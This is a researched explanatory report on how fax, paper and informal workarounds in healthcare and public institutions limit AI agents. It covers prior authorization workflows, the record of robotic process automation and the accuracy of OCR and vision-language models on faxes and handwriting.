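# How faxes, paper queues and informal workarounds limit AI agents in real institutions

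## Why institutions still run on faxes, paper and workarounds

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. To get an insurer's permission for a scan, for instance, an agent might look up the patient's cover, gather the relevant notes, fill in the request and come back the next day for the answer. Developers build and test agents mostly on clean digital interfaces, but much of the work in hospitals, insurers and public offices is done by fax, letter and telephone, on old software, and according to undocumented habits.

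An agent can get another organisation's data most easily through an API, a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. A clinic's software might send an insurer's computer a membership number and get back the details of the patient's cover, without anyone opening a web page. Where no API exists, a computer-use agent can use the screen as a person does, by reading, clicking and typing. It would log in to the insurer's website and fill in the form field by field. It can't handle a letter or a phone call this way, because there is no screen to use.

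A legacy workflow is an established way of working that depends on old software, paper, fax, telephone or unwritten habit. German nursing homes have a typical one. Denny, Gundlack and colleagues (2026), in *‘The GP’s offices are far away and the gain would be great.’*, interviewed 13 staff from seven homes, who dealt with their residents' family doctors mostly by phone and fax. One head of nursing described sending a request at eight in the morning and waiting 24 hours for the reply. (The interviews ended in April 2022, so some of these homes may have moved on since.)

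Within such a workflow, an analogue step conveys information on paper, by fax image or by voice rather than as structured data. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of an Automated Solution for Electronic Information Exchange* (Gottumukkala, 2023) describes one that occurs when a patient moves from an American hospital to a care home. A paper summary travels with the patient, and staff at the home retype the allergies and medications into their own system because the two record systems follow different data standards. A fax delivered to an email inbox is still analogue because it is a picture of a page.

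An exception is a case that a process's normal rules don't cover and that someone must handle separately. For example, a fax might give a patient's nickname and no date of birth, so staff can't tell whose chart it belongs to. A workaround is a departure from the official procedure that staff use to get the work done. Some of the nursing-home staff admitted to Denny and colleagues that they had messaged doctors on WhatsApp, regardless of data-protection rules, because they got answers faster.

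### One prior authorization, from order to decision

In the United States, a clinic must often get permission, called prior authorization, before it provides certain treatments or tests, such as an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The permission comes from the payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for the care).

1. The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the clinic keeps patients' records. Digital.
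2. A member of staff checks that the patient has cover and that the plan wants permission for this scan. The first answer nearly always comes back electronically. The second may take a search through the payer's website, or a call. Digital, with an analogue fallback.
3. Staff attach one standard code for the scan and another for the diagnosis. Digital.
4. They collect the supporting documents: the doctor's notes from the chart, and proof that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The physiotherapist works elsewhere and faxed the record over, so the chart holds it as an image. Partly analogue.
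5. They submit the request. It can go as a standard message from computer to computer, or through the payer's web portal, where staff type in the details and upload the documents. Both routes are digital, although an uploaded scan remains an image. Or it can go by fax, post or telephone, all analogue.
6. A reviewer at the payer finds a page missing and faxes back a request for more information. Staff must match that fax to the right patient and the right request, find the page and send it. Analogue.
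7. Days pass, and someone at the clinic phones to ask where the request stands. Sometimes the doctor has to argue the case with a physician who works for the payer. Analogue, and nothing of the call survives except what somebody types up afterwards.
8. The payer decides, and the notice arrives in the portal (digital) or by fax or letter (analogue).
9. Staff enter the decision and its reference number in the EHR, and a scheduler books the scan. The entry is digital, but if the notice came on paper a person carries the information across by hand.

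The last two steps matter because an unnoticed denial stops treatment just as an accepted one does. In The Hospitalist, Goodman, an associate professor of medicine at UC San Diego Health, recalled a patient who went a week without a drug because of a denial. The denial could be corrected once Goodman knew about it. Denials are common. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports denial rates for standard requests of 12% in Medicare Advantage (private plans for older people), 14% in privately managed Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 18% in plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. Clinics and patients rarely appeal, but when they do, 67% of Medicare Advantage denials and 47% of Medicaid denials are overturned.

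Most of the analogue steps in this example happen between two organisations. The work inside the clinic, and presumably inside the payer, is already largely digital.

### How common the analogue steps are

CAQH, an industry body that surveys how American health plans and medical providers exchange administrative messages, found in its latest index that 40% of medical prior authorizations were fully electronic, up from 35% and 31% in the previous two editions (CAQH, 2025). For payment claims, which pass between the same parties, the share was 98%, so the parties can connect their computers when the message is standard enough. The fully electronic share of attachments, which are supporting documents, fell from 32% to 24%. Some of that fall may be temporary because, as ADA News points out, the index's data are from 2024, the year a ransomware attack on the clearing company Change Healthcare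 pushed many clinics and payers back to portals and manual work.

The other 60% of requests include those sent through portals, which CAQH counts as only partly electronic, along with faxes. A survey by the insurers' association AHIP (2025) gives a better estimate of the analogue share. Its members reported that providers sent 45% of requests for medical services and 47% of those for drugs by phone, fax or post. The two surveys drew on different samples, and AHIP was arguing that doctors and hospitals should modernise, but the figures are roughly consistent, since portals would account for most of the gap.

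Replacing fax machines with digital systems does not eliminate the manual work of handling faxes. *Fax isn't dead in healthcare but it can be replaced* (Harrop, 2026) reports a 17 March 2026 poll by the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), which represents American medical practices. Of 292 respondents, 73% said they had a digital fax system fully integrated with their records and workflows, and 24% said they did not. Many of the same respondents described staff who still sorted, labelled and filed each incoming fax by hand. When MGMA offered graded answers in a separate survey of 302 practice leaders, 64% placed themselves below full integration. MGMA's *Agentic Impact for Intake and Beyond* (2026) attributes the difference to the poll's yes-or-no question, which is plausible. An AI vendor sponsored the poll and the survey report also had outside support, so neither is a disinterested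 source on how badly practices need automation. The stricter measure is still the relevant one for an AI agent, because the agent needs the right data in the right chart.

German businesses have cut back on fax for years. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, found that 95% of firms faxed at least sometimes in 2018 and 77% in 2024 (*In 3 von 4 Büros wird noch gefaxt*, 2024). The share that faxed often fell from 49% to 25% over the same period, then to 18% in *Deutsche Büros nehmen Abschied von Papier und Aktenordner* (2025). It rose to 22% in Bitkom's newest survey, *KI übernimmt Büroaufgaben* (2026), published on 1 December. Bitkom's earlier samples were about 600 firms, so the rise could be chance, but it hardly suggests that fax is disappearing. Bitkom also found in the 2026 survey that one in five firms plans to use AI agents in the office, while 41% often send letters,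 up from 39% the year before.

Radiotherapy shows the same contrast more sharply. *Survey in radiation oncology departments in Germany, Austria, and Switzerland* (Janssen, El Shafie and colleagues, 2023) received answers from 120 departments, about a third of those contacted. About 43% used AI to outline organs and tumours on scans. To communicate with outside partners, 72% used fax and 63% used the post, and 57% moved data on compact discs. Some departments evidently used both AI and fax.

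In some places the core is on paper too. *The Flow of Healthcare Information in Rural and Remote Settings* (Macklin, Woods and Sullivan, 2026), part of an assessment that ended in 2021, analysed interviews with 57 staff in six health systems in Queensland, Australia, and found that information moved largely on paper. Allied health workers who visited several services each brought their own software, and the only shared solution they could find was that "everyone prints stuff out and puts it in a paper chart." Family doctors sent records by fax and post. One interviewee described sites still on slow copper cabling, and another described a township that went two weeks without a mobile signal.

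### Why the old channels survive

A fax machine is useful because everyone else has one. The sender doesn't need an account with the recipient or any knowledge of the recipient's software. Among German firms that still faxed in 2024, 56% told Bitkom that they could not avoid it when dealing with public authorities, by far the most common reason, and 25% said that customers expected it. Only 2% of firms can communicate with authorities entirely digitally even now, according to Bitkom's *Analoge Ämter bremsen Wirtschaft aus* (2026). An American clinic that unplugs its fax line risks losing patients, because other doctors send referrals by fax. Physicians Practice's *12 steps to finally kill the fax machine in your practice* (2026) therefore advises retiring the lines one workflow at a time.

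So nobody gains much by switching alone. The nursing-home staff wanted a shared digital system with their doctors but doubted that it would come voluntarily. One told Denny and colleagues that legislation would have to decide it, "so that everyone does the same." In American prior authorization, providers lag behind payers even with a legal deadline. Federal rules require many payers to offer an API for these requests in 2027, according to CMS's *Electronic prior authorization industry commitments finalized proposed rulemaking*. CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability Chartbook Module* (2025) reports that by summer 2025 about 63% of medical plans were developing one, compared with about 20% of providers. The provider figure overstates their progress because it leaves out more than 100 that had not begun or did not know. On average, plans expected to handle 60% of their requests through the new APIs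 in 2027, while providers expected 33%. The samples are small, but the gap matters because a payer's API can carry only the requests that providers send through it.

People often give privacy law as the reason for keeping fax, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Bitkom's 2024 survey, only 10% of faxing firms cited legal requirements. More cited well-established fax processes (35%), habit (27%) or the need for proof of delivery (27%), and 43% thought fax safer than the post. Janssen and colleagues suggest that partners lack secure email accounts, and note that experts doubt whether fax complies with European data-protection law. In their data, German departments relied on fax in 80% of cases, Austrian ones in 13% and Swiss ones in 8%. The Austrian and Swiss groups were very small (13 and 11 departments), but the gap is large, and departments in these neighbouring countries can buy the same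 equipment. Austrian law restricts fax to exceptional cases, and all the Swiss departments used email. Rules and custom therefore seem to explain the gap better than technology does.

Cost, lack of expertise and old software also keep institutions on fax and paper. Each prior authorization that a clinic sends as a standard electronic message instead of by fax, email or post saves 15 minutes, according to CAQH (2026). A large hospital can recover the price of an interface from that saving. A small practice may not, and it also has to find someone who understands the new standard. In CAQH's survey, 46% of medical providers named lack of such expertise as a main obstacle, while health plans' main difficulty was fitting the new API to their existing systems. Old software often has no API, or has one that follows a different standard from the software at the other end. Makers of radiotherapy machines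 also require closed internal networks that connect poorly to the rest of the hospital.

Fax is also easier to use than many record systems and delivers only the few pages a doctor wants, according to Stanford Medicine's *Why Your Doctor's Office Still Depends on a Fax Machine*. It can also serve as a backup when the network fails, though only 6% of the German firms that fax gave that as a reason.

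Some organisations benefit when faxing continues. ECRI's *The “Cockroach of American Medicine”*, a patient-safety organisation's summary of a press article, reports that the US government paid hospitals to digitise their records but not to share them, and that competition between EHR vendors left those records even more isolated. Vendors have little reason to make it easy for customers to move their data elsewhere. Payers may also benefit, because a tiresome process discourages requests and appeals, and KFF's figures suggest that many refusals that are never appealed would be overturned if they were. This gives payers a motive but doesn't prove that they keep the process tiresome on purpose. They also bear the cost of handling faxes, and their own association wants clinics to stop sending them. Clinics that keep faxing avoid the expense and risk of changing systems. Newer companies that sell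 AI to read and sort incoming faxes also depend on faxing for their business.

Few of these obstacles come from limits in the AI models themselves. A more capable model can read a blurred page better, but it cannot make a family doctor's office adopt a shared system or give a payer's old database an API. How much these obstacles matter for AI agents depends on which of three effects they have. They may limit autonomy by making an agent stop and wait for a person at each analogue step. They may create hazards because an agent acts on a misread fax or never learns of a phone call. Or they may lead institutions to redesign the process so that the analogue step disappears before any agent has to deal with it.

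## What robotic process automation achieved and why its robots broke

Organisations were automating office work on old software well before AI agents existed. Their main tool was robotic process automation (RPA), in which a program called a robot logs in to the same screens as the staff and repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes according to fixed rules. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes this approach as "outside-in", because the robot works on top of existing systems without changing them. The robot needs no API, which makes RPA very attractive to hospitals and public offices whose software has none.

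Robots typically take over "swivel-chair" processes, in which a person takes information from one system, applies some rules and types the result into another. *Robotic Process Automation* (Wewerka and Reichert, 2020) reviewed 63 publications, including 15 case studies, and found that most of the processes companies had automated were of this sort. It describes suitable work as frequent, standardised and governed by clear rules, with few exceptions. Some of the publications add that the inputs should already be digital and structured, which rules out a faxed referral.

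### How a robot does its work

Suppose a clinic receives referrals through a web portal and staff retype them into the EHR because the two programs share no API. To build a robot, someone either draws the steps as a flowchart or performs the task on screen while the RPA software records each step. Then they add the rules that a clerk would apply without thinking.

The robot has to find the right box or button each time it runs, and screen position is a poor guide because windows move. *About Selectors*, by the large RPA vendor UiPath, describes software that instead stores a selector, a short description of the element's attributes and of the elements that contain it, and the robot looks for a match. The selector for a date-of-birth box might specify a text field named "DOB" on a form named "New referral" in the EHR's main window.

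A night's run could then go like this:

1. The robot logs in to the portal and the EHR with its own username and password.
2. It places each new referral in a queue as a separate item.
3. It takes the first item and reads the patient's name, date of birth, insurance number and referring doctor from the portal's fields.
4. It applies the rules. The insurance number must have the right number of digits, for example, and exactly one patient in the EHR must match the name and date of birth.
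5. If the referral passes, the robot opens the chart, types in the values and saves them.
6. It writes the outcome to a log and takes the next item.

Some referrals won't pass, and what happens to them depends on the cause. UiPath's *Business Exception Vs Application Exception* uses the term "application exception" for a technical fault, such as a program that has stopped responding, after which the robot can try again later. A "business exception" means that the data don't meet the requirements of the task, for example because a phone number is incomplete. The software doesn't retry such an item by default, since it would fail again, so it makes sense to notify a person. At the clinic, staff would get the referral with a missing digit and the patient who seems to have two charts. The standards body IEEE included this human role in its 2017 definition of RPA, which Wewerka and Reichert quote.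 Under that definition, the robot delivers its result "with human exception management".

### How robots break

A robot can break when the screen it works on changes. If the EHR's supplier renames the "DOB" field "Date of birth", a clerk will hardly notice, but the robot's selector may no longer match anything. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a system of AI agents for desktop computers, notes that reordering buttons or relabelling menus is enough to break an RPA script. UiPath's *Troubleshooting selectors* lists other causes of failure, including browser updates, slow programs, unexpected pop-up windows and differences between the test computer and the live one. A developer can reduce the risk by having the robot search for a field's label instead of relying on the screen's layout, but the next release may change the label too, as The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA)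 bots break* points out.

A robot that keeps running with an error can do much more damage than one that stops, because it repeats the mistake on every item. In *Risks of Robotic Process Automation*, a master's thesis that drew 88 risks from 107 documents, Brites (2022) warns that any error can become systematic in this way. In *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the Office of Inspector General of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, similarly warned that a robot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed.

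Other failures begin with a case nobody foresaw. When the mobile operator Telefónica O2 took advance orders for the iPhone in Britain, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each wanted only one phone, but the robot sent them several. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) report in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* that the company had thought its rules sufficient and then had to add "common sense" ones. Staff had been supplying these missing rules themselves. Edlich and Sohoni give a probably more typical example in *Burned by the bots*. Fetching a salary statement, apparently a single task, requires a different set of systems when the employee goes on maternity leave.

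The process may also change while developers are still building the robot. Edlich and Sohoni, partners at the consultancy McKinsey, warn that a new regulation requiring a small change to an application form can undo months of work on an almost finished robot. One robot at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took about three years to complete, and by then staff had processed by hand the transactions it was meant for, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023).

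Robots need accounts, which can cause problems even when the script works. A robot can't log in if its password has expired. Robots that do log in can be mistaken for intruders. In O2's first trial, the robot completed so many transactions so quickly that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder, and the manager responsible, Wayne Butterfield, nearly lost his job. GSA was slow to remove employees' access after it retired robots. It had assigned 56 employees to run 24 robots that it later retired, and for 55 of them it failed to remove access within the 14 days that its policy allowed. One retired robot had handled social security numbers, and the people who ran it kept their access for more than four months.

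Finally, many robots have no one looking after them. HUD depended on contractors to build and repair its robots and stopped funding the contract in March 2022. Two federal employees managed the programme alongside other duties, and HUD's own staff could not properly maintain a robot that stopped working. The office in charge didn't know that two robots were out of use, or that another was doing live work in an environment meant only for testing. The RPA software could have kept central logs, but neither HUD nor its contractor had realised that it wasn't doing so. GSA's rules required continuous monitoring, weekly log reviews and a yearly review of each robot, but GSA did none of these. The employees who were supposed to review the logs never had access to them. In February 2023 the agency dropped all three requirements, which its RPA managers considered unrealistic.

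Mika Vainio-Mattila, a partner at an RPA services firm, told The Enterprisers Project that robots need "more maintenance than traditional IT solutions". The firm sells that maintenance, but the claim is plausible. A robot depends on the screens of every program it uses, and the people who update those programs may not know the robot exists.

### Where robots worked

O2 is the best-known success. In 2010 it tried RPA on two simple, frequent tasks: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying a credit to an account. The trial took two weeks. The IT department was sceptical, so a second team automated SIM swaps and another task with a conventional process-management system. That also worked and took three weeks, but it needed software developers, whereas O2 could train back-office staff to build robots. O2 projected that automating ten processes with RPA would pay for itself in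 ten months, compared with up to three years for the conventional system.

By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of its back-office volume. Three trained employees had automated 15 core processes. Lacity and colleagues put the three-year return on investment at 650 to 800% and report that calls from customers chasing a request fell by more than 80% a year. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), the journal version, gives slightly lower returns of up to 200% a year.

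Blue Prism, which made O2's robots, sponsored the 2015 research, and many of the details come from Butterfield, who ran the programme, so the reported returns deserve some caution. The volume of work is harder to doubt, since O2 kept adding robots for five years. O2 was also unusually well prepared. It knew to the second how long staff took over each process, removed unnecessary steps before automating anything, and didn't automate any process where a robot would save fewer than three full-time jobs.

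Expansion still caused problems at O2. At first, the robots ran two to three times slower than people, and the company needed about 16 weeks to fix the servers that supported them. The machine that coordinated 20 robots then failed when O2 quadrupled their number.

Hospitals have reported smaller but more carefully described gains. Jung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Robotic Process Automation for Cancer Registry Data Abstraction*, studied a South Korean hospital where researchers copy details from patients' records into cancer registries. With a robot, the average time per patient fell from 19.5 to 5.1 minutes for stomach cancer and from 25.4 to 17.8 minutes for breast cancer. The times with the robot include people checking everything it extracted and making the remaining entries by hand. At the hospital's 2024 volumes, the saving would come to about 260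 hours a year.

The study timed only 31 stomach and 24 breast cancer cases, compared them with historical records and did not count the robot's errors. The timing covered three weeks in the autumn of 2020, soon after the robot was completed, so it provides little evidence about upkeep, and the hospital's developers expected trouble if its screens changed often. The robot saved far less time on the breast cancer registry than on the stomach cancer registry, even though it covered 83 of 121 items for breast cancer and only 70 of 168 for stomach cancer. Jung and colleagues think that breast cancer records are more fragmented and contain more narrative text, but they did not test this.

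At National Taiwan University Hospital, 11 employees checked 28 reports every day for mistakes in insurance claims. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *A case study of lean digital transformation through robotic process automation* that this took 1,220 minutes in total, including 377 minutes of file handling, which meant opening emails and reports and filtering for the right wards. After a robot took over the file handling, the process took 380 minutes less. Because the two figures are so close, the robot evidently replaced the file handling and left the checking to people. The hospital had also standardised the reports and discarded outdated ones before it built the robot, which accounts for some of the improvement.

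*Implementation and Evaluation of an Offline RPA-Based Scheduling Visualization Tool for Radiotherapy* describes a third hospital example, a robot that copied appointments from existing record screens into a calendar in a median of 3.9 minutes. Staff estimated that the same work had taken them 22.5 minutes, but nobody had timed it, so there was no measured baseline.

The broader evidence is favourable but rather weak. In Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017), a survey by another consultancy, organisations reported that their robots paid for themselves in under a year. RPA met or exceeded expectations for 92% on compliance, 90% on quality and 86% on productivity, but for only 59% on cost. Leslie Willcocks, one of the researchers behind the O2 study, told Outsourcing Journal that 13 detailed case studies from 2015 and 2016 showed considerable benefits but surprisingly slow take-up.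 The academic literature comes from a small group of researchers. Willcocks and Mary Lacity each co-wrote eight of the 63 publications that Wewerka and Reichert reviewed. Wewerka and Reichert did not assess the publications' quality separately, because doing so would probably have excluded relevant work.

### Where the savings disappeared

HUD reported in March 2022 that 14 robots were saving it 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general checked with the offices that were supposed to be using them and found seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours. Two of the others had been double-counted, two had been abandoned before going into use, and three were finished but idle. One of the idle robots, which had taken three years to complete, accounted for 9,100 of the claimed hours.

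Some of HUD's robots were not worth building. The department spent at least $489,885 on one to email employees who were late with their security training. It would have saved 100 hours a year, but HUD never put it into use. The inspector general thought the department's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have done the job. Another robot cost at least $408,238 and was expected to save 316 hours a year. Over five years, that is about $250 for each hour saved. HUD had also advertised that a robot cut the time needed to list open grants from 40 hours of an employee's time to 30 seconds. The inspector general later examined what seems to be the same project, a robot that sent survey letters to grant recipients. By then HUD had reduced its scope, and the expected saving had fallen from 2,100 hours a year to 24.

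The HUD Office of Inspector General cited GSA as an example of what other agencies had achieved, with more than 100 robots and an estimated 430,000 hours saved, but noted that it had not checked the numbers. Nine months later, GSA's own inspector general checked an earlier claim of 240,000 hours saved a year and judged it inaccurate and unreliable. GSA had not confirmed the savings with the people who used the robots or recorded what each robot cost.

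GSA had 119 robots running by December 2022. Some were presumably useful, but nobody could say how useful. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found that GSA had since taken appropriate steps to address both measurement and costs.

Private companies also struggled to expand from a few robots to many. Edlich and Sohoni spoke to dozens of executives and heard of several programmes on hold, but also of local successes, such as a mining company that saved 90 working days a year in its finance department. They argue that automating 30% of people's tasks does not cut costs by 30%, because each person does many things and a robot takes over only some of them. The obstacles were often organisational. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) cites a 2019 survey in which 40% said they could not analyse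 which processes should come first, while 24% reported a shortage of skills.

### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

The most repeated statistic about RPA, that 30 to 50% of first projects fail, comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a short brochure by the consulting firm EY. EY wrote that "we have seen as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. The brochure doesn't give the number of projects or define failure, which could mean anything from a late start to an abandoned robot. EY also explained that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it would have seen a higher failure rate than is typical.

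Later publications stated the figure more firmly, apparently without new data. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributes it to "an EY study". *Automation*, from the rival consultancy ISG, says "some studies show" that up to 50% fail.

So the figure is a consultant's impression and can't be used as a failure rate for RPA, let alone for AI agents. It does suggest that failed first attempts were common enough for a firm with projects in 20 countries to write about them. Instead of the technology, EY blamed ten common mistakes, including choosing the wrong process, having no business case and not deciding who would run the robots afterwards. EY sold help with these things, but HUD's inspector general, who had no such commercial interest, found much the same mistakes at HUD.

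### What carries over to AI agents

Two of RPA's weaknesses, its dependence on fixed selectors and its difficulty with free text, matter much less for AI agents. A computer-use agent can look for the button that submits the form, wherever it is and whatever its label, although how reliably agents do this needs testing. RPA vendors have adopted the idea too, and UiPath now offers "semantic" selectors that find an element by its purpose. *Hybrid Approach to Automation, RPA and Machine Learning* (2018) noted that hand-written rules were hard to maintain when the inputs included emails, faxes, scanned paper and phone calls. A language model can read a doctor's letter and find the sentence about physiotherapy without a rule for every possible phrasing. An agent might also have questioned the repeated iPhone orders, though O2 could not have listed in advance which oddities it would catch.

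Agents still face exceptions, but the mix differs from the one robots faced. EY advised companies to automate the easiest 70% of a process first, because the remaining 30% often needed convoluted exception handling and could double the delivery time. Agents should be able to handle the part of that 30% where robots failed only because the information was in an unusual form. They can't resolve a case by reading if the information is missing. If a referral arrives without an insurance number and no system the agent can reach contains it, someone has to ask the patient or the referring doctor.

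AI agents have almost the same ownership and maintenance problems as robots. A better model would not have saved HUD's half-million-dollar reminder emails. When a payer changes its requirements, somebody has to find out and correct the agent's instructions, just as somebody had to correct the robot's script. Agents also need accounts and passwords. GSA's slowness in removing access would be more serious with agents, because an agent can use the same access in many more ways than a fixed script.

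Logs are more important with AI agents than they were with RPA robots. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020) tested the RPA tools then on the market and found that their logs omitted some actions and recorded others wrongly, because developers used the logs mainly for debugging. This was often tolerable with a robot, since anyone who wanted to know what it had done could read the script. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so if the log is incomplete, the institution may have no way to find out why a referral ended up in the wrong chart.

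## Turning faxes, scans and handwriting into usable data

Before an RPA robot or an AI agent can act on a faxed referral, a person or another program has to turn the page image into data. Even a small clinic can have a lot of this work. *Prioritization of Free-Text Clinical Documents* describes a Massachusetts practice with two doctors and a nurse practitioner that received more than 5,000 pages of clinical reports a month by fax, post and electronic link.

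### From the fax line to the work queue

Suppose a hospital sends a clinic an eleven-page fax. It contains a cover sheet, a colonoscopy report and a pathology report for one patient, and a referral letter for another. The clinic's intake process has seven stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | The call on the fax line | An image file of eleven pages | A page is missing or too faint to read |
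| Splitting | The image file | Four separate documents | The last page of the pathology report ends up in the referral letter |
| Classification | One document | A label, such as "colonoscopy report" | The pathology report gets the colonoscopy label |
| Reading | The image of each page | Text | "50 mg" becomes "500 mg" |
| Extraction | The text and its layout | Named values, such as "follow-up: 3 years" | The date of birth lands in the field for the date of the procedure |
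| Patient matching | Name, date of birth and other identifiers | One chart in the EHR | No chart fits, or the wrong one does |
| Routing | The labelled and matched document | A task in someone's work queue | An urgent referral joins the routine queue |

A modern model may perform several of these stages in one pass, but it can still make each of the errors. Early mistakes also affect later stages. *Large Language Models for Page Stream Segmentation* (2024) warns that bad splitting can make classification and extraction impossible.

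Splitting is hard because the clue that connects two pages may be far away. *RICoT* (Khatri, Malagavalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment notice on page 11 that belongs to an invoice on page 1, a connection that only the headers reveal. In their method, a language model reads the file in order and keeps a short record of what it has seen. On a standard test, which joins old tobacco-industry documents into files of about 29 pages, the best version scored 0.847 out of 1. A document counted as correct only if it had exactly the right pages, so roughly 15% of documents had a page too many or too few. Khatri and colleagues did not test the method on medical faxes.

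### Visible garbage and fluent mistakes

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns a picture of text into text. Older OCR programs mostly go by the shapes of the characters. On a poor fax they may turn "clinic" into "c1inlc", which a person or a simple dictionary check will catch. (They can also misread a 6 as an 8, which is much harder to spot.)

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. It transcribes a page piece by piece, using both the image and learned patterns of which words usually follow one another. These patterns help it read smudged words, but they can also lead it to write a plausible word that isn't on the page.

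*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models (VLMs) with traditional text-recognition programs on 175 documents from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most were typewritten, and the black-and-white microfilm scans have much the same defects as a bad fax. On the median page, the best VLM, Qwen 3.6, had a character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 11.9% for the older program Tesseract. The averages were closer, at 11.2% and 20.9%, because Qwen 3.6 did very badly on a few pages. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text over and over. Another traditional program, docTR, had a slightly lower average error rate than Qwen 3.6 in the same mode.

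Other mistakes hardly affected these error rates but were more serious. VLMs added names to lists of people and replaced people and countries with different ones, usually where the image was perfectly legible. Gardella and colleagues had instructed the models to mark unreadable text and not to invent any, but most models still wrote plausible words for an unreadable patch. These words differed between models, so comparing two models' outputs might expose some inventions.

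VLMs can also correct errors in text that they should copy exactly. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 clean pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. A VLM will often transcribe "prbolem" as "problem". On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.7 percentage points and that of the worst VLM by 6.9 points. Some VLMs also made several times as many errors on the unaltered words. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same pattern in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, where all five VLMs strayed further from the altered text than either traditional program did.

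Developers may be able to fix this. In Lee and colleagues' English test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was as faithful as traditional OCR, and many of the VLMs that did worse were small. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tested models on artificially degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers trained a small model to separate reliable from unreliable parts of the image, and it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on answers without invented content.

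### The scanners that changed numbers

Silent substitution, in which an equally convincing wrong value replaces the right one, is older than VLMs. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes the classic case, from July 2013, in which a scanned construction plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. The false digits were sharp and neatly aligned. Text recognition was switched off, so these were not OCR errors.

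The cause was compression. To save space, the scanners cut each page into small patches, kept one copy of any patches that seemed identical, and reused that copy across the page. When the software wrongly matched a 6 with an 8, it could put a perfectly formed 8 where the 6 had been.

Xerox initially said that users would see altered numbers only if they changed two settings, a claim that HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* carried as a correction. Kriesel then reproduced the problem at the settings Xerox recommended. Xerox confirmed a software fault that had existed for eight years and began issuing patches for what Kriesel estimates were hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2, the image format involved, from archives, although Kriesel blames Xerox's faulty use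 of the format rather than the format itself.

A more capable model would not have helped with these scans, because it would have correctly read an 85 that was itself wrong. People noticed the errors only because the scans gave a large room a small area and showed costs out of order when they should have been ascending. An AI agent could make similar checks, but it would have no reason to question a plausible wrong number, such as an incorrect dose within the normal range. If the clinic had thrown away the paper, nobody could establish the correct dose.

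### Recent tests on forms and handwriting

AI models now read structured forms fairly well. In *RAPTOR+*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) created 223 synthetic referral forms for suspected bowel cancer, with handwritten notes, crossings-out and varied layouts. On the 47 forms kept back for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.2% of the fields right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.6%. A small open model trained on the other forms reached 96.1%.

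In the study, each model also had to draw a box around the evidence for each value, so that a clinician could check it quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave both a correct value and an accurate box for only 0.2% of fields, or 1% under a looser standard for the boxes. The specially trained model did so for 61%, or 75% under the looser standard. Someone who can't trust the boxes has to search the whole form to check a value.

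Results are much worse on handwritten prescriptions. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 200 prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Overall scores ranged from 62% for Claude Opus 5 to 68% for GPT-5.6. On the hard-to-read fields, all of which human annotators had managed to read, the models scored 46 to 51%. They scored 47 to 58% on the medicines, but the marking there was strict. It gave no credit for near misses and included the active ingredient, which a prescription rarely states. The models also had no drug database to consult, so a real system might do better.

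All four models also filled in fields that were blank on the sheet. GPT-5.6 did this for 7% of blank fields and Claude Opus 5 for 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which attempted the most hard-to-read fields, also filled in the most blanks. A clinic that wants a model to attempt more hard-to-read fields may therefore get more invented entries too.

Claude Opus 5 scored more than 30 points lower on prescriptions than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did on referral forms. The two tests have different marking rules, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in documents. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a clinic unless the test used documents like its own.

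### How small error rates add up

A referral form might have 20 fields. If software gets each field right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 95% accuracy per field, roughly what the better models achieved on the bowel cancer forms, the share would be 64%. Reducing it to 1% would require about 99.95% accuracy per field.

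In practice errors are not independent, because one smudged page tends to produce several. GPT-5.6's scores on the prescriptions ranged from 23% to 98%, which suggests that its mistakes were concentrated on the difficult sheets. This clustering means fewer documents contain errors. With 99% accuracy per field, the share of documents with at least one error could be as low as 1%, if all the errors fell in the same few documents, and can't exceed 20%, so the 18% figure is near the pessimistic end.

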